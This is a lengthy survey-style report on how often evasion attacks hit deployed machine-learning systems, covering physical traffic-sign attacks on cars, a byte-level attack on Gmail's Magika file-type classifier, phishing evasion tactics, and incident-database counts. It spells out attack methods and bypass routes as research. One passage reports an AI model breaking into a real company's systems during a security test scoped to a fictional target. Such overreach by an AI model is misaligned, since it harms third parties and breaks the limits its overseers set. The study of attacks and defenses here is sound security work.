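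The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it all three times in the other two. Both of those two combinations involved a stop sign and the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred their attacks between research models. The published rates also did not predict which attack would work best. FTE never worked despite a published rate of 89.8%, while RP2, with a published rate of 18.9%, made a car miss the sign every time in one combination.

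Each combination was tested only three times. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs in about a third of such tests, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. Doing more runs is difficult because each one needs a car and a driver, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier tests on commercial cars made only one attempt per attack.

The cars also handled signs differently from the research models. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. The team calls this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores a sign and its position until it passes that position.

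This makes signs harder to hide, because a single moment of correct detection is enough to defeat the attack. It makes false signs easier to plant, for the same reason. Suppose there are $m$ moments at which the car could store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are

$$\text{hiding: } f^m, \qquad \text{planting: } 1-(1-f)^m .$$

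With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting 97%. Earlier papers averaged success over video frames, which would give both attacks a score of 50%.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to rescore the three hiding attacks, this time with full access to the research models they attacked. They printed the stickers, filmed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, and averaged the estimates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

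| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

A sign is also easier to hide from a faster car, because the car has less time to detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time in any one second and the car needs a second to store a sign, the simple formula gives a 79% chance of hiding the sign over 30 metres at 30 mph. At 5 mph the car takes six times as long to cover that distance, and the chance drops to 24%. Driving at a safe, low speed on the parking roof therefore probably made the cars look somewhat more robust than they would be on a road.

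Spatial memorisation cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, though. The one car without it recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, and the one car the attacks fooled had it. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since every combination in the car tests either worked all three times or failed all three times. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models may explain the failures as much as spatial memorisation does.

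A later project, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), exploited the memory by planting false signs. It used an image generator to design posters that resemble graffiti or advertising logos but that a detector classifies as a stop or speed limit sign. On research models, 60-centimetre posters worked in 83.3% of video frames on average, though the stop sign version worked in only 47.8% at night. The team reports 97% success on the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands. The posters count as evasion only under a definition as loose as NIST's, because there is no original sign for them to alter slightly. But they do show that the low success rate for hiding signs is a poor guide to the success rate for planting false ones.

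### The file-type model in Gmail's malware scanner

The clearest case of a computed attack succeeding against a product comes from Google. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the software that checks Gmail attachments, with the Gmail team's permission.

Running Gmail's most thorough malware scanners on every file would take too many resources. Gmail first checks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs. One tool it uses to identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had reported that Magika sent 11% more files to specialised scanners than the older rules did. Magika's developers had not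 designed it to withstand attacks, and had invited outsiders to look for adversarial examples.

An attacker could therefore bypass the PDF scanner by getting Magika to misidentify a malicious PDF as another type of file. Gmail may then send the PDF to a scanner that doesn't check for PDF malware.

Google had also published Magika's weights. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail was running the same version, so they sent sample files through Gmail and confirmed that it behaved the same way. The parameters were identical at the time. Gmail's scanner as a whole was secret, but anyone could download this part of it and compute its gradients exactly, which gave attackers the white-box access that is usually a worst-case assumption.

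The attack adapts a method that two members of the team had helped develop for finding text that makes chatbots disobey their rules. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's answer, tries replacements, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues measured the perturbation by the number of bytes changed, an L0 budget. They acknowledge that this number has limited practical meaning, since nobody inspects a file byte by byte and an attacker can change a thousand bytes if the malware still runs. But it does indicate how fragile the model is, and it lets researchers compare defences.

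The researchers first altered files without requiring that they still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. They then changed only bytes that a program ignores or treats as free text, such as comments, so that each file kept its format and function. On seven formats that attackers commonly use, including PDF, ZIP and Word files, this version fooled Magika 90% of the time with at most 13 changed bytes, and every time with no limit on the number. Thirteen bytes are 0.85% of what Magika reads, though they are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes.

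The 90% figure measures only how often Magika named the wrong file type, although the paper's abstract links it directly to sending malware over Gmail. Nasr and colleagues describe only one proof of concept against the full pipeline, and it needed several other steps. Gmail blocks some files by their extension and appears to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers removed the extension. To get past the signature check, they started from a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise. They also altered it so that the older, rule-based tools would misidentify its type. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

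The attachment would have arrived with no file extension. It opened normally in the PDF viewer on one version of Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it. The researchers confirmed that the malware in the proof-of-concept files still worked, but did not check every format.

Gmail's other layers therefore made the attack take more work but did not stop it. The result does not give a success rate for malware sent through Gmail. Measuring that would require sending many malicious files and recording how many Gmail caught with and without the changed bytes.

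### Secret weights and a secret key

Nasr and colleagues tested several versions of a defense that leaves the public model unchanged and runs a different, private one in Gmail. Most versions failed against an attacker with enough computing power.

The researchers first retrained Magika from a new random start and kept the new model private. Adversarial examples made with one substitute model, with ten bytes changed, still fooled the private model 35% of the time. But an attacker can train many substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them, which raised the success rate close to that of a direct attack. The researchers also tested a private model that read its 1,536 bytes from secret positions in the file. Using up to 4,096 substitutes that each read different positions, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but training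 against 15-byte attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, which would cause many errors at Gmail's volume.

The defence they adopted scrambles the input with a secret key. It splits the bytes into blocks of 16 and puts each block through a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. Under a given key, the same block always produces the same output, so the private model can still learn the patterns that mark a file type. An attacker who does not know the key cannot predict how changing a byte will change the model's input. More rounds would hide more, but they would also destroy the patterns and reduce accuracy. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

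| Model under attack | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Magika, files need not stay valid | The exact weights | 5 | 90% |
| Public Magika, seven formats that must stay valid | The exact weights | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained private model | One substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with one round of AES | 512 substitutes with other keys | 50 | 20% |

The drop from 90% to 20% reflects both the scrambling and the lack of access to the weights, which only the first attacker had. The fairer comparison is with the other private models, where large sets of substitutes brought success back up to about 90%, and by that comparison the defence still looks strong. Part of the remaining 20% may not come from transfer, since Nasr and colleagues found that changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

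Nasr and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who work from the public model. Someone with the key and the private weights could still compute an attack directly, and someone who could send a very large number of test files might find one by trial and error. Google put the defended model into Gmail before the paper came out, and Nasr and colleagues say none of the attacks they describe still work there.

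### How many systems a successful trial exposes

Researchers made every attack in these trials, on cars and email accounts they had permission to use. Like the laboratory error rates, the results estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, not how often attacks occur. The results also poorly represent products in general, because researchers pick targets they expect to be weak and adjust the attack until it works. McAfee judged that its attack could feasibly cause harm but called the work "highly academic at this time".

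Trials can be more useful for making rough estimates of exposure, meaning how many systems have the weakness. Stumpf calculated that as many as 5.7 million vehicles from several manufacturers might have the camera chip in the tape test. McAfee had tried the tape only on Teslas. About 50,000 Teslas had that hardware, and fewer would have had the version of cruise control that followed the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands. If models within a brand use different cameras or software, the true share could be much smaller.

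Exposure also depends on how easily the owner of a system can change it. Google protected every Gmail user at once by replacing one model. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye told McAfee of any plans to fix the older cars, which cannot easily take the newer hardware. Those cars will probably misread the taped sign for as long as they are driven.

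## Field data: how real attackers get past running detectors

The best records of evasion by real offenders come from phishing, in which a fake website imitates a well-known company's site to steal passwords or card numbers. Some detectors compare a screenshot of a page with genuine pages from the brands they protect. If the page looks like PayPal's login form but has a different address, it is probably phishing. A phisher imitating PayPal therefore wants a page that looks right to the victim but that the model does not match to PayPal.

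### The uncertain pages of July 2022

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company that runs a deep-learning detector of this kind. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. The vast majority of these pages were "out of distribution", meaning they differed from everything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

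Two researchers examined each of the 100 pages and tried to infer how its maker had got past the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
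| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Images in place of forms, or several forms | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Anyone with an ordinary image editor could have used nearly all of these tactics, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques are decades old. They found no sign that any attacker had computed a gradient.

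The title of their paper overstates this finding. On the accompanying poster, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". To be certain how someone made a page, researchers would have to ask that person.

It is also unclear how many of the 100 pages involved evasion in the strict sense of altering an input on purpose to cause an error. The detector makes the same mistake whether a phisher blurred a logo to confuse it or copied a small picture and enlarged it.

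### How the company's queue selects pages

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how such a queue fills up. Their data came from a company they call Sigma, whose detector was at least very similar, and three of them had also worked on the earlier case study. Sigma's models compare each new page with the stored pages of every brand the company tracks. If the page is identical to a stored one, the system treats it as genuine. Otherwise, it takes the highest confidence that the page is imitating some brand, and does one of three things:

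- If the confidence is high, it classifies the page as phishing.
- If the confidence is low, it classifies the page as harmless, on the assumption that it belongs to some unknown company.
- If the confidence is in between, it sends the page to a queue for analysts, whose answers help to improve the detector.

The queue therefore leaves out the most successful evasions, because a page that lowers the detector's confidence far enough goes straight to the user without an analyst seeing it. This matters particularly for computed attacks. The method that Biggio and colleagues used on PDF files pushes a sample as far past the boundary as the limit on changes allows, which would put a phishing page in the low range. A search for the smallest change would stop just past the threshold for "phishing", so the resulting page would be more likely to end up in the queue.

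Phishing pages without a logo also tend to get a low score, because the detector has little to compare. *TraceScope*, a 2026 paper on a system that examines suspicious links interactively, reports results for pages that used generic "security update" templates with no trademarked logo. Existing detectors found between roughly 0% and 12% of these pages, while the new system found 56%. The existing detectors were research models, but Sigma's system relies on the same kind of visual resemblance.

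The sample of 100 is also small. Even if the pages had been chosen at random, finding no computed perturbations among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. That calculation also assumes the researchers would have recognised a perturbation, but they inferred the tactics by looking at the pages, and a change of one or two grey levels would be invisible to them. If the page also had a blurry logo, they could easily have attributed the evasion to the blur.

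Most of the 9,000 pages that got past the detector's strict threshold were simply unlike the training data, although Draganovic and colleagues call all of them "evasions". Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. The 9,000 is also a count, not a rate, because the company did not say how many phishing pages the detector had processed that month.

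### Six thousand failures of research detectors

A study of a much larger collection of phishing pages found similar results. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) spent 25 months visiting addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that shares such reports. They kept about 451,000 pages imitating 270 brands and used them to test detectors from published research. With updated reference images, six of these detectors caught between 31% and 88% of the pages that imitated brands they covered. For each of the six, the researchers then examined 1,000 randomly chosen missed pages by hand.

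Ji and colleagues retrained these models themselves, so the people who made the phishing pages had no access to them and were not trying to beat them in particular. The failures are examples of real phishing pages that a visual detector misses, but they are not evidence that anyone altered a page to evade one.

Ji and colleagues sorted the failures of the four models that compare logos. In 2,402 of 4,000 cases (60%), the page differed visibly from the genuine one. The most common difference was an outdated logo or design (458 cases). Others included combining the logo with other elements (282), placing text over images (281), removing the logo (217) and changing its colour (203).

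Some missed detections may involve no evasion. The model Phishpedia, for example, missed some pages because companies had changed their logos and its reference list was outdated. When Ji and colleagues added recent logos to the list, its detection rate on familiar brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%, which means it could now detect more than half of the pages it had missed.

The other 40% of failures are more relevant to small perturbations, because the logos looked much like genuine ones. Ji and colleagues set aside the cases in which the model had analyzed the wrong part of the page, along with pages that failed for other reasons, such as the lack of a login form. That left 934 pages on which a model had found the right logo but scored it as too different from the original. Most scores were moderately below the threshold for a match. For Phishpedia, whose threshold was 0.83, 190 of 206 scores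 were between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be learning to keep a logo convincing while staying under the threshold.

The evidence for this is weak. Every missed logo scores below the threshold, so a low score doesn't show why the logo was missed. Of the 934 pages, 633 came from PhishZoo, an older, unreliable model that also flagged 94% of legitimate pages as phishing. The image measurements don't suggest faint perturbations either. One of them is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two pictures are more alike. Ji and colleagues count the pages that score above 4, but a score of 4 corresponds to a typical error of about 160 grey levels out of 255. Changing every pixel by 8 levels would give a score of about 30. The researchers also had to choose a genuine logo to compare with each missed one, so a poor match could have hidden a small change.

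Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, which helps explain why phishers might not bother with computed changes. They paired the genuine pages of 110 brands with lookalike addresses and measured how often Phishpedia flagged them.

| Change to the logo | Pages that Phishpedia detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 60.9% |
| New font | 34.7% |
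| Blurring | 32.2% |
| Removal | 11.4% |

Deleting the logo was far more effective than either gradient-based attack. A perturbation computed against the exact model and its whole pipeline might have worked better, but a phisher would rarely have access to either.

The collection also has gaps. It includes only addresses that someone had already reported, and about 61% of the sites were no longer reachable when the crawler tried them. Ji and colleagues then kept only groups of more than 20 similar screenshots, which covered over 90% of what they had collected. This was a sensible way to remove error pages, but it would also have removed any page carefully built for a few victims, where a computed attack might be most worthwhile.

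### Whether evasive pages also deceive people

A phishing page altered to get past a detector still fails if it looks wrong to the victim, so two groups of researchers showed such pages to people.

Draganovic and colleagues recruited 126 people, mostly from German-speaking countries, without telling them that the questionnaire was about phishing. Each person saw 20 screenshots, 18 of phishing pages that had got past Sigma's strict threshold and two of genuine pages. For each screenshot, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it showed a popular brand's webpage. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who knew the brand were slightly easier to fool than those who did not.

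These ratings probably overstate how convincing the average evasive page is. Sigma supplied hundreds of pages, most of them poorly made, and the researchers selected 18 that ranged from very easy to hard to recognise. They put the hardest first to avoid raising suspicion. The question was also ambiguous, because someone might agree that a page shows Netflix without considering whether Netflix made it.

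Yuan and colleagues told 470 people in the United States that their study was about detecting phishing, then showed each of them seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four pages that the researchers had altered to fool their own detector and four from the collection of 100 that real phishers had made.

| Phishing page | Answers that correctly called it phishing |
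|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Made by real phishers and missed by the commercial detector | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: typing errors added | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: password left visible | 56% |
| Altered by the researchers: small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered by the researchers: background replaced | 50% |

The real evasive pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, but they still deceived people in 37% of cases, even though everyone was looking for fakes. Part of the gap may reflect differences in the brands or in how well the pages were made, rather than the evasion itself. The ordinary pages came from a collection published in 2018 and covered 15 brands, while the real evasive pages came from 2022 and covered only eight.

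People who spotted a fake had often not noticed what the attacker had changed. Of 89 coded comments on pages with a new background, only three mentioned the background. On the real evasive pages, 22% of comments mentioned the text and 9% the logo, although the most common tactics on the list of 100 included blurring, replacing or stretching the logo. Victims have no original to compare the page with, so they can overlook a very large change if the result looks like something a company might have published, yet recognize a fake from one misspelled word.

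Most laboratory work on images tries to keep the perturbation invisible, which solves a problem that phishers do not have.

### Spam, malware and network intrusion

Image spam, which Roli and colleagues described, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Spammers added visible random noise to their pictures, but recipients could still read the advertisement.

Later spam systems are harder for attackers to probe. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries, and only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system combines results from several layers and delays its response, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved. An attack like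 ECLIPSE, which needs thousands of queries per picture, would be hard to run against this system.

Even people who can query a detector freely do not always use an algorithm to evade it. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The entrants were not criminals, but they had a reason to use an algorithm, since it should have reduced the number of queries they needed.

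Malware differs because nobody looks at the altered file. Attackers often disguise a malicious program by packing it, which means compressing or encrypting its code and adding a short routine that restores the code when the program runs. Almost every byte of the file changes, yet the program behaves as before. The packing software computes the new bytes without using the detector's model. Makers of legitimate software also pack their programs, to save space or protect their code, so packing alone is not evidence of evasion.

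An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, point out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, test each one and keep the best. They expect this to work much like their own method, which uses the gradient to find the important bytes sooner. An analyst who later recovered the file might not be able to tell which method produced it.

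For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese's conclusion that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. It argues that intruders cannot obtain a deployed model's gradients, and that the measurements these detectors use are too interdependent for an attacker to adjust separately. The first argument usually holds, but not for Magika, whose weights Google has published.

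The known cases compare as follows:

| Altered input | Size of the change | How attackers made it | Whether a person would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing page with an altered logo or name | Limited to part of the page, but often large there | Apparently by hand | Often not |
| Phishing page without a logo | Removes the main visual clue | By hand | Possibly, if the victim expects a logo |
| Image spam | Large | By turning text into pictures and adding random noise | Yes, but the message stays readable |
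| Packed malware | Almost every byte | With packing software that ignores the detector's model | No, because the program runs as before |

### Email that passed every filter

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers in place, so the collection avoids the main weakness of Sigma's queue by including attacks that the detectors rated as harmless. It misses the most dangerous messages, which fooled the employees too.

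To study these messages, the researchers had to build a tool that could get past cloaking. A cloaked website shows a harmless page to anything that looks like a security scanner and the phishing page to everyone else. The detector may then correctly classify the page it receives. Cloaking evades the detector, but it doesn't make the model misclassify the phishing page, because the model never receives that page. *TraceScope* describes another way around the filters, in which scammers put their forms on Google Forms so that the address has a good reputation. A survey that counts these tricks as evasion attacks on AI models will include many attacks that would work equally well against a detector with no AI in it.

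### Which meaning of "most prevalent" the field data support

These studies support the claim that evasion in the broad sense is a routine part of phishing and spam. They cannot show that it is the most common attack on deployed models, because each study covered only inputs to a detector. A queue of suspicious webpages would not reveal model theft or poisoned training data. Ranking the attacks by frequency requires a source that could have recorded all of them.

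The field data contain no confirmed case of an attack using small computed perturbations. This doesn't establish that there were none, since the researchers worked mostly from screenshots and from pages that a detector had already flagged as suspicious. Still, their absence is plausible because removing a logo works so well. A better test would compare logos on pages that the detector had passed with high confidence against the genuine logos, to see whether the differences follow the detector's gradient more closely than expected by chance. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic research on adversarial examples, but their own case study did not include such a test.

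Apruzzese and colleagues counted papers on adversarial machine learning, which includes evasion, poisoning and model theft, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 among 1,549 papers. Of the 88, 78 considered only deep learning, although Facebook's spam detector uses deep learning mainly for the few events that get past its other checks.

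## Incident records and surveys: how often each kind of attack is reported

Unlike the phishing records, public incident collections and surveys of people who build AI systems cover evasion alongside poisoning and model theft, in which an attacker copies a model without its owner's permission. Their counts are small, and many of the recorded attacks are experiments.

### What MITRE ATLAS counts

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of those techniques in use. According to MITRE (2023), the catalogue draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, which attack a system to test it.

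Outsiders can propose case studies for ATLAS. Most of the contributors MITRE lists for a project that expands ATLAS are security companies, banks and technology firms. Trend Micro, a security company, announced its own accepted case in 2025 and called it "both rare and highly impactful", noting that ATLAS had accepted only 31 since 2020. Security companies gain publicity from published cases, while fraud victims usually gain very little, so demonstrations are probably overrepresented in the collection.

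The number of case studies in ATLAS has grown quickly. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) found 15, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 as of September 2025, and EC-Council, a security training body, gives a more recent total of 57.

EC-Council calls all 57 ATLAS cases "real-world case studies", which is misleading because some were exercises. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists each case as either an "incident" or an "exercise". The incidents include the 2022 compromise of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the exercises include a 2019 case in which Brown University researchers targeted OpenAI's GPT-2 language model.

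In September 2025, MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique as "feasible" (it has worked in research), "demonstrated" (it has worked in a test on a realistic system) or "realized" (an attacker has used it in a real incident). The grades don't measure frequency, so a technique that criminals have used once gets the same grade as one they use every day.

Neither MITRE's release notes nor EC-Council's summary breaks down the total by type of attack. Doing so would require some judgment, because a single case can involve several techniques.

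### Evasion cases in ATLAS

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, discuss four ATLAS cases that involve evasion or could have led to it. The one most like a laboratory attack concerns Proofpoint, whose service scans email for spam. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint wrote its model's outputs into the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent many emails, collected the outputs and used them to train a substitute model. They could then compute attacks on the substitute and try them on the real filter, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF detectors. The method was realistic, but nobody used it to send spam.

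The best-known real crime in the collection is an attack on a Chinese tax system that checked users' identities by face recognition. According to the account reproduced in PromptRiskDB, the attackers bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, then registered accounts in the victims' names. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes. A virtual camera app on modified phones sent these videos to the face recognition service in place of the camera's picture, and the service accepted them. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that two people began the scheme in 2018, sent invoices through a fake company and collected $77 million.

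AVID files this case under "Adversarial Example". Eykholt and colleagues call it a real case of adversarial evasion, though "more of a brute-force attack". It is evasion in the broad sense, since the attackers manipulated the input and the system wrongly let them in. However, the face in the video was the victim's, so the face-matching component may well have given the right answer. The system failed by accepting an animated photograph as a live person. The record contains no evidence that the attackers computed a small perturbation.

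In one of the other two cases, researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector. In the other, researchers at another company found a badly configured server containing source code and passwords that belonged to Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police. The leak could have helped someone prepare an evasion attack, but Eykholt and colleagues do not report that anyone used it that way.

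Two more ATLAS cases come from red teams. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes how MITRE's own team fooled a commercial face identification service. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a team at the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass identity checks in a test environment. This attack closely resembles the tax fraud.

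Only one of these six cases was a crime that used evasion. The six are not a random sample of the 57, so the share of real attacks in ATLAS as a whole could be quite different.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, is much larger and has a different purpose. Journalists, users and researchers submit incidents, and reviewers check each one by hand (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). In March 2026 the database had 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Entry numbers have since passed 1,620.

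In the AI Incident Database, an incident is any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system. The database therefore includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest that followed a face recognition error, neither of which requires an attacker. In other entries, the AI system is the attacker. One from July 2026, in the database's *AI agent system developers* list, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a security test that should have involved only a fictional target.

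The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, labels 51% of them as intentionally caused. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, and in such cases the AI is usually the offender's tool, so the figure does not mean that half of the incidents were attacks on AI.

The classification is also too coarse to rank attacks. MIT's class for security attacks, as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), covers exploiting weaknesses in AI systems, the tools used to build them, and hardware, so evasion, poisoning and prompt injection can all fall into it. The database also has more detailed labels, but they are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently.

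Piao and colleagues linked 320 of the 1,130 incidents recorded up to the end of 2024 to 47 AI vendors. The classes that cover model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of the 320, or fewer than 32 incidents, which is a rough upper limit on the number involving adversarial examples. Toxic content and false or misleading information accounted for 47%.

Academic research has very different priorities. Piao and colleagues also examined 359 papers on AI security and safety from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction together accounted for more than half of them. Evasion may therefore be among the most studied attacks, but the combined figure does not show whether it ranks first.

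Some larger counts of "real-world attacks" rely on looser methods. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* searched the AI Incident Database for the word "attack" between 2018 and 2022 and kept 60 entries after removing duplicates. Such a search can also find cases where someone used AI to attack a person or company. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) labels several of the database's cases "traditional" rather than adversarial.

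Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from what they call a MITRE ATLAS dataset. That is almost nine times the number of case studies in ATLAS, so most of the 500 must come from somewhere else. The analysis sorts the attacks by whether they target the model, the data or the deployment, so it would not show how the kinds of attack rank by frequency even if every entry were a real attack.

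### The search for adversarial examples

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradient computations. They found none, so they turned to the phishing data from July 2022.

An incident can enter the database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises its cause and makes it public. An attack using a faint perturbation could be missed at any of these stages, so the absence of such attacks from the database doesn't show that nobody has used one. It is still evidence that computed perturbations aren't the most common attack on deployed models, because if they were, at least a few would probably have been reported.

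Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed the literature separately and also found limited evidence of real attacks. But both searches are several years old, and the database has since grown a great deal.

### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Surveys can capture incidents that never become public, but many cover respondents' fears rather than their experience. For a 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about the attacks on machine learning that they feared. Poisoning was the largest concern, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Raff and colleagues add that the organisations came from 11 industries and that only six were ready to assign staff to make their models robust. These answers help explain companies' priorities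 but do not show which attacks had happened.

Grosse and colleagues asked about both. Their 2022 survey covered 139 practitioners, whom they recruited mainly through personal contacts, online communities and direct messages, without payment. They asked whether participants had already experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then read the descriptions and sorted them:

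| What the participant described | Participants | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| No description, or too vague to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

The survey includes three reports of evasion and two of poisoning. Five reports cannot split more evenly than that, so we cannot tell from the survey which attack is more common.

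Evasion's lead over poisoning also depends on two doubtful reports of image recognition errors that led self-driving vehicles to plan dangerous paths. The participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two reports, poisoning leads by two to one. The remaining evasion report described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. One of the poisoning reports was vague, but the other specifically described employees of a partner company who were labelling training data, feared that automation would replace them, and delayed or sabotaged the work.

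Answers to other questions gave more evidence of both attacks. One participant had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered a spam and abuse filter, then share tips for getting past it. This is evasion in the broad sense, but it came up in an answer about a different attack and is not among the three cases. Three participants mentioned having been exposed to poisoning when they explained why they considered it relevant. Participants rarely mentioned exposure to the other attacks. At least one participant had seen poisoning only in a security test.

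Participants' concerns gave a clearer ranking of the attacks. Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges. Seven answers mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model theft. Ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, came up 35 times. When participants later rated the relevance of individual attacks, poisoning again worried them most, as it had the organisations in Kumar's study.

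These ratings are a poor guide to how often attacks occur. Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more worried about them, but not significantly more likely to have experienced a circumvention. Participants who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs, that the attack did not fit their use of AI, or that nobody would have a reason to try it.

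### Opportunities for attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed practitioners to find out how many systems are open to each attack (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They questioned 271 people between April and July 2023, of whom 201 completed the whole questionnaire. They also asked whether participants had encountered an attack and how likely participants thought they were to notice one. Most of the analysis concerns what outsiders can access.

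| Type of attack | Access that an outsider needs | Share of participants whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box evasion | Can submit inputs | 34.6% |
| White-box evasion | Can submit inputs and has the model | 4.1% |
| Model theft | Can submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Poisoning, directly | Can reach the training data | 6.6% |

Poisoning could have at least as many opportunities as evasion, because an attacker might poison a public source, such as a website, from which a company later collects its training data. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack that needs to alter 5% of the training data could affect about 40% of the models in this way, provided that the company's quality checks do not catch it. Without this route, evasion and theft appear to have far more opportunities than poisoning.

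These figures describe access but don't measure how often attackers use it. A company may let anyone query a model that nobody has a reason to attack. Grosse and colleagues recruited people who work with AI models or data and excluded those who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about prompt injection.

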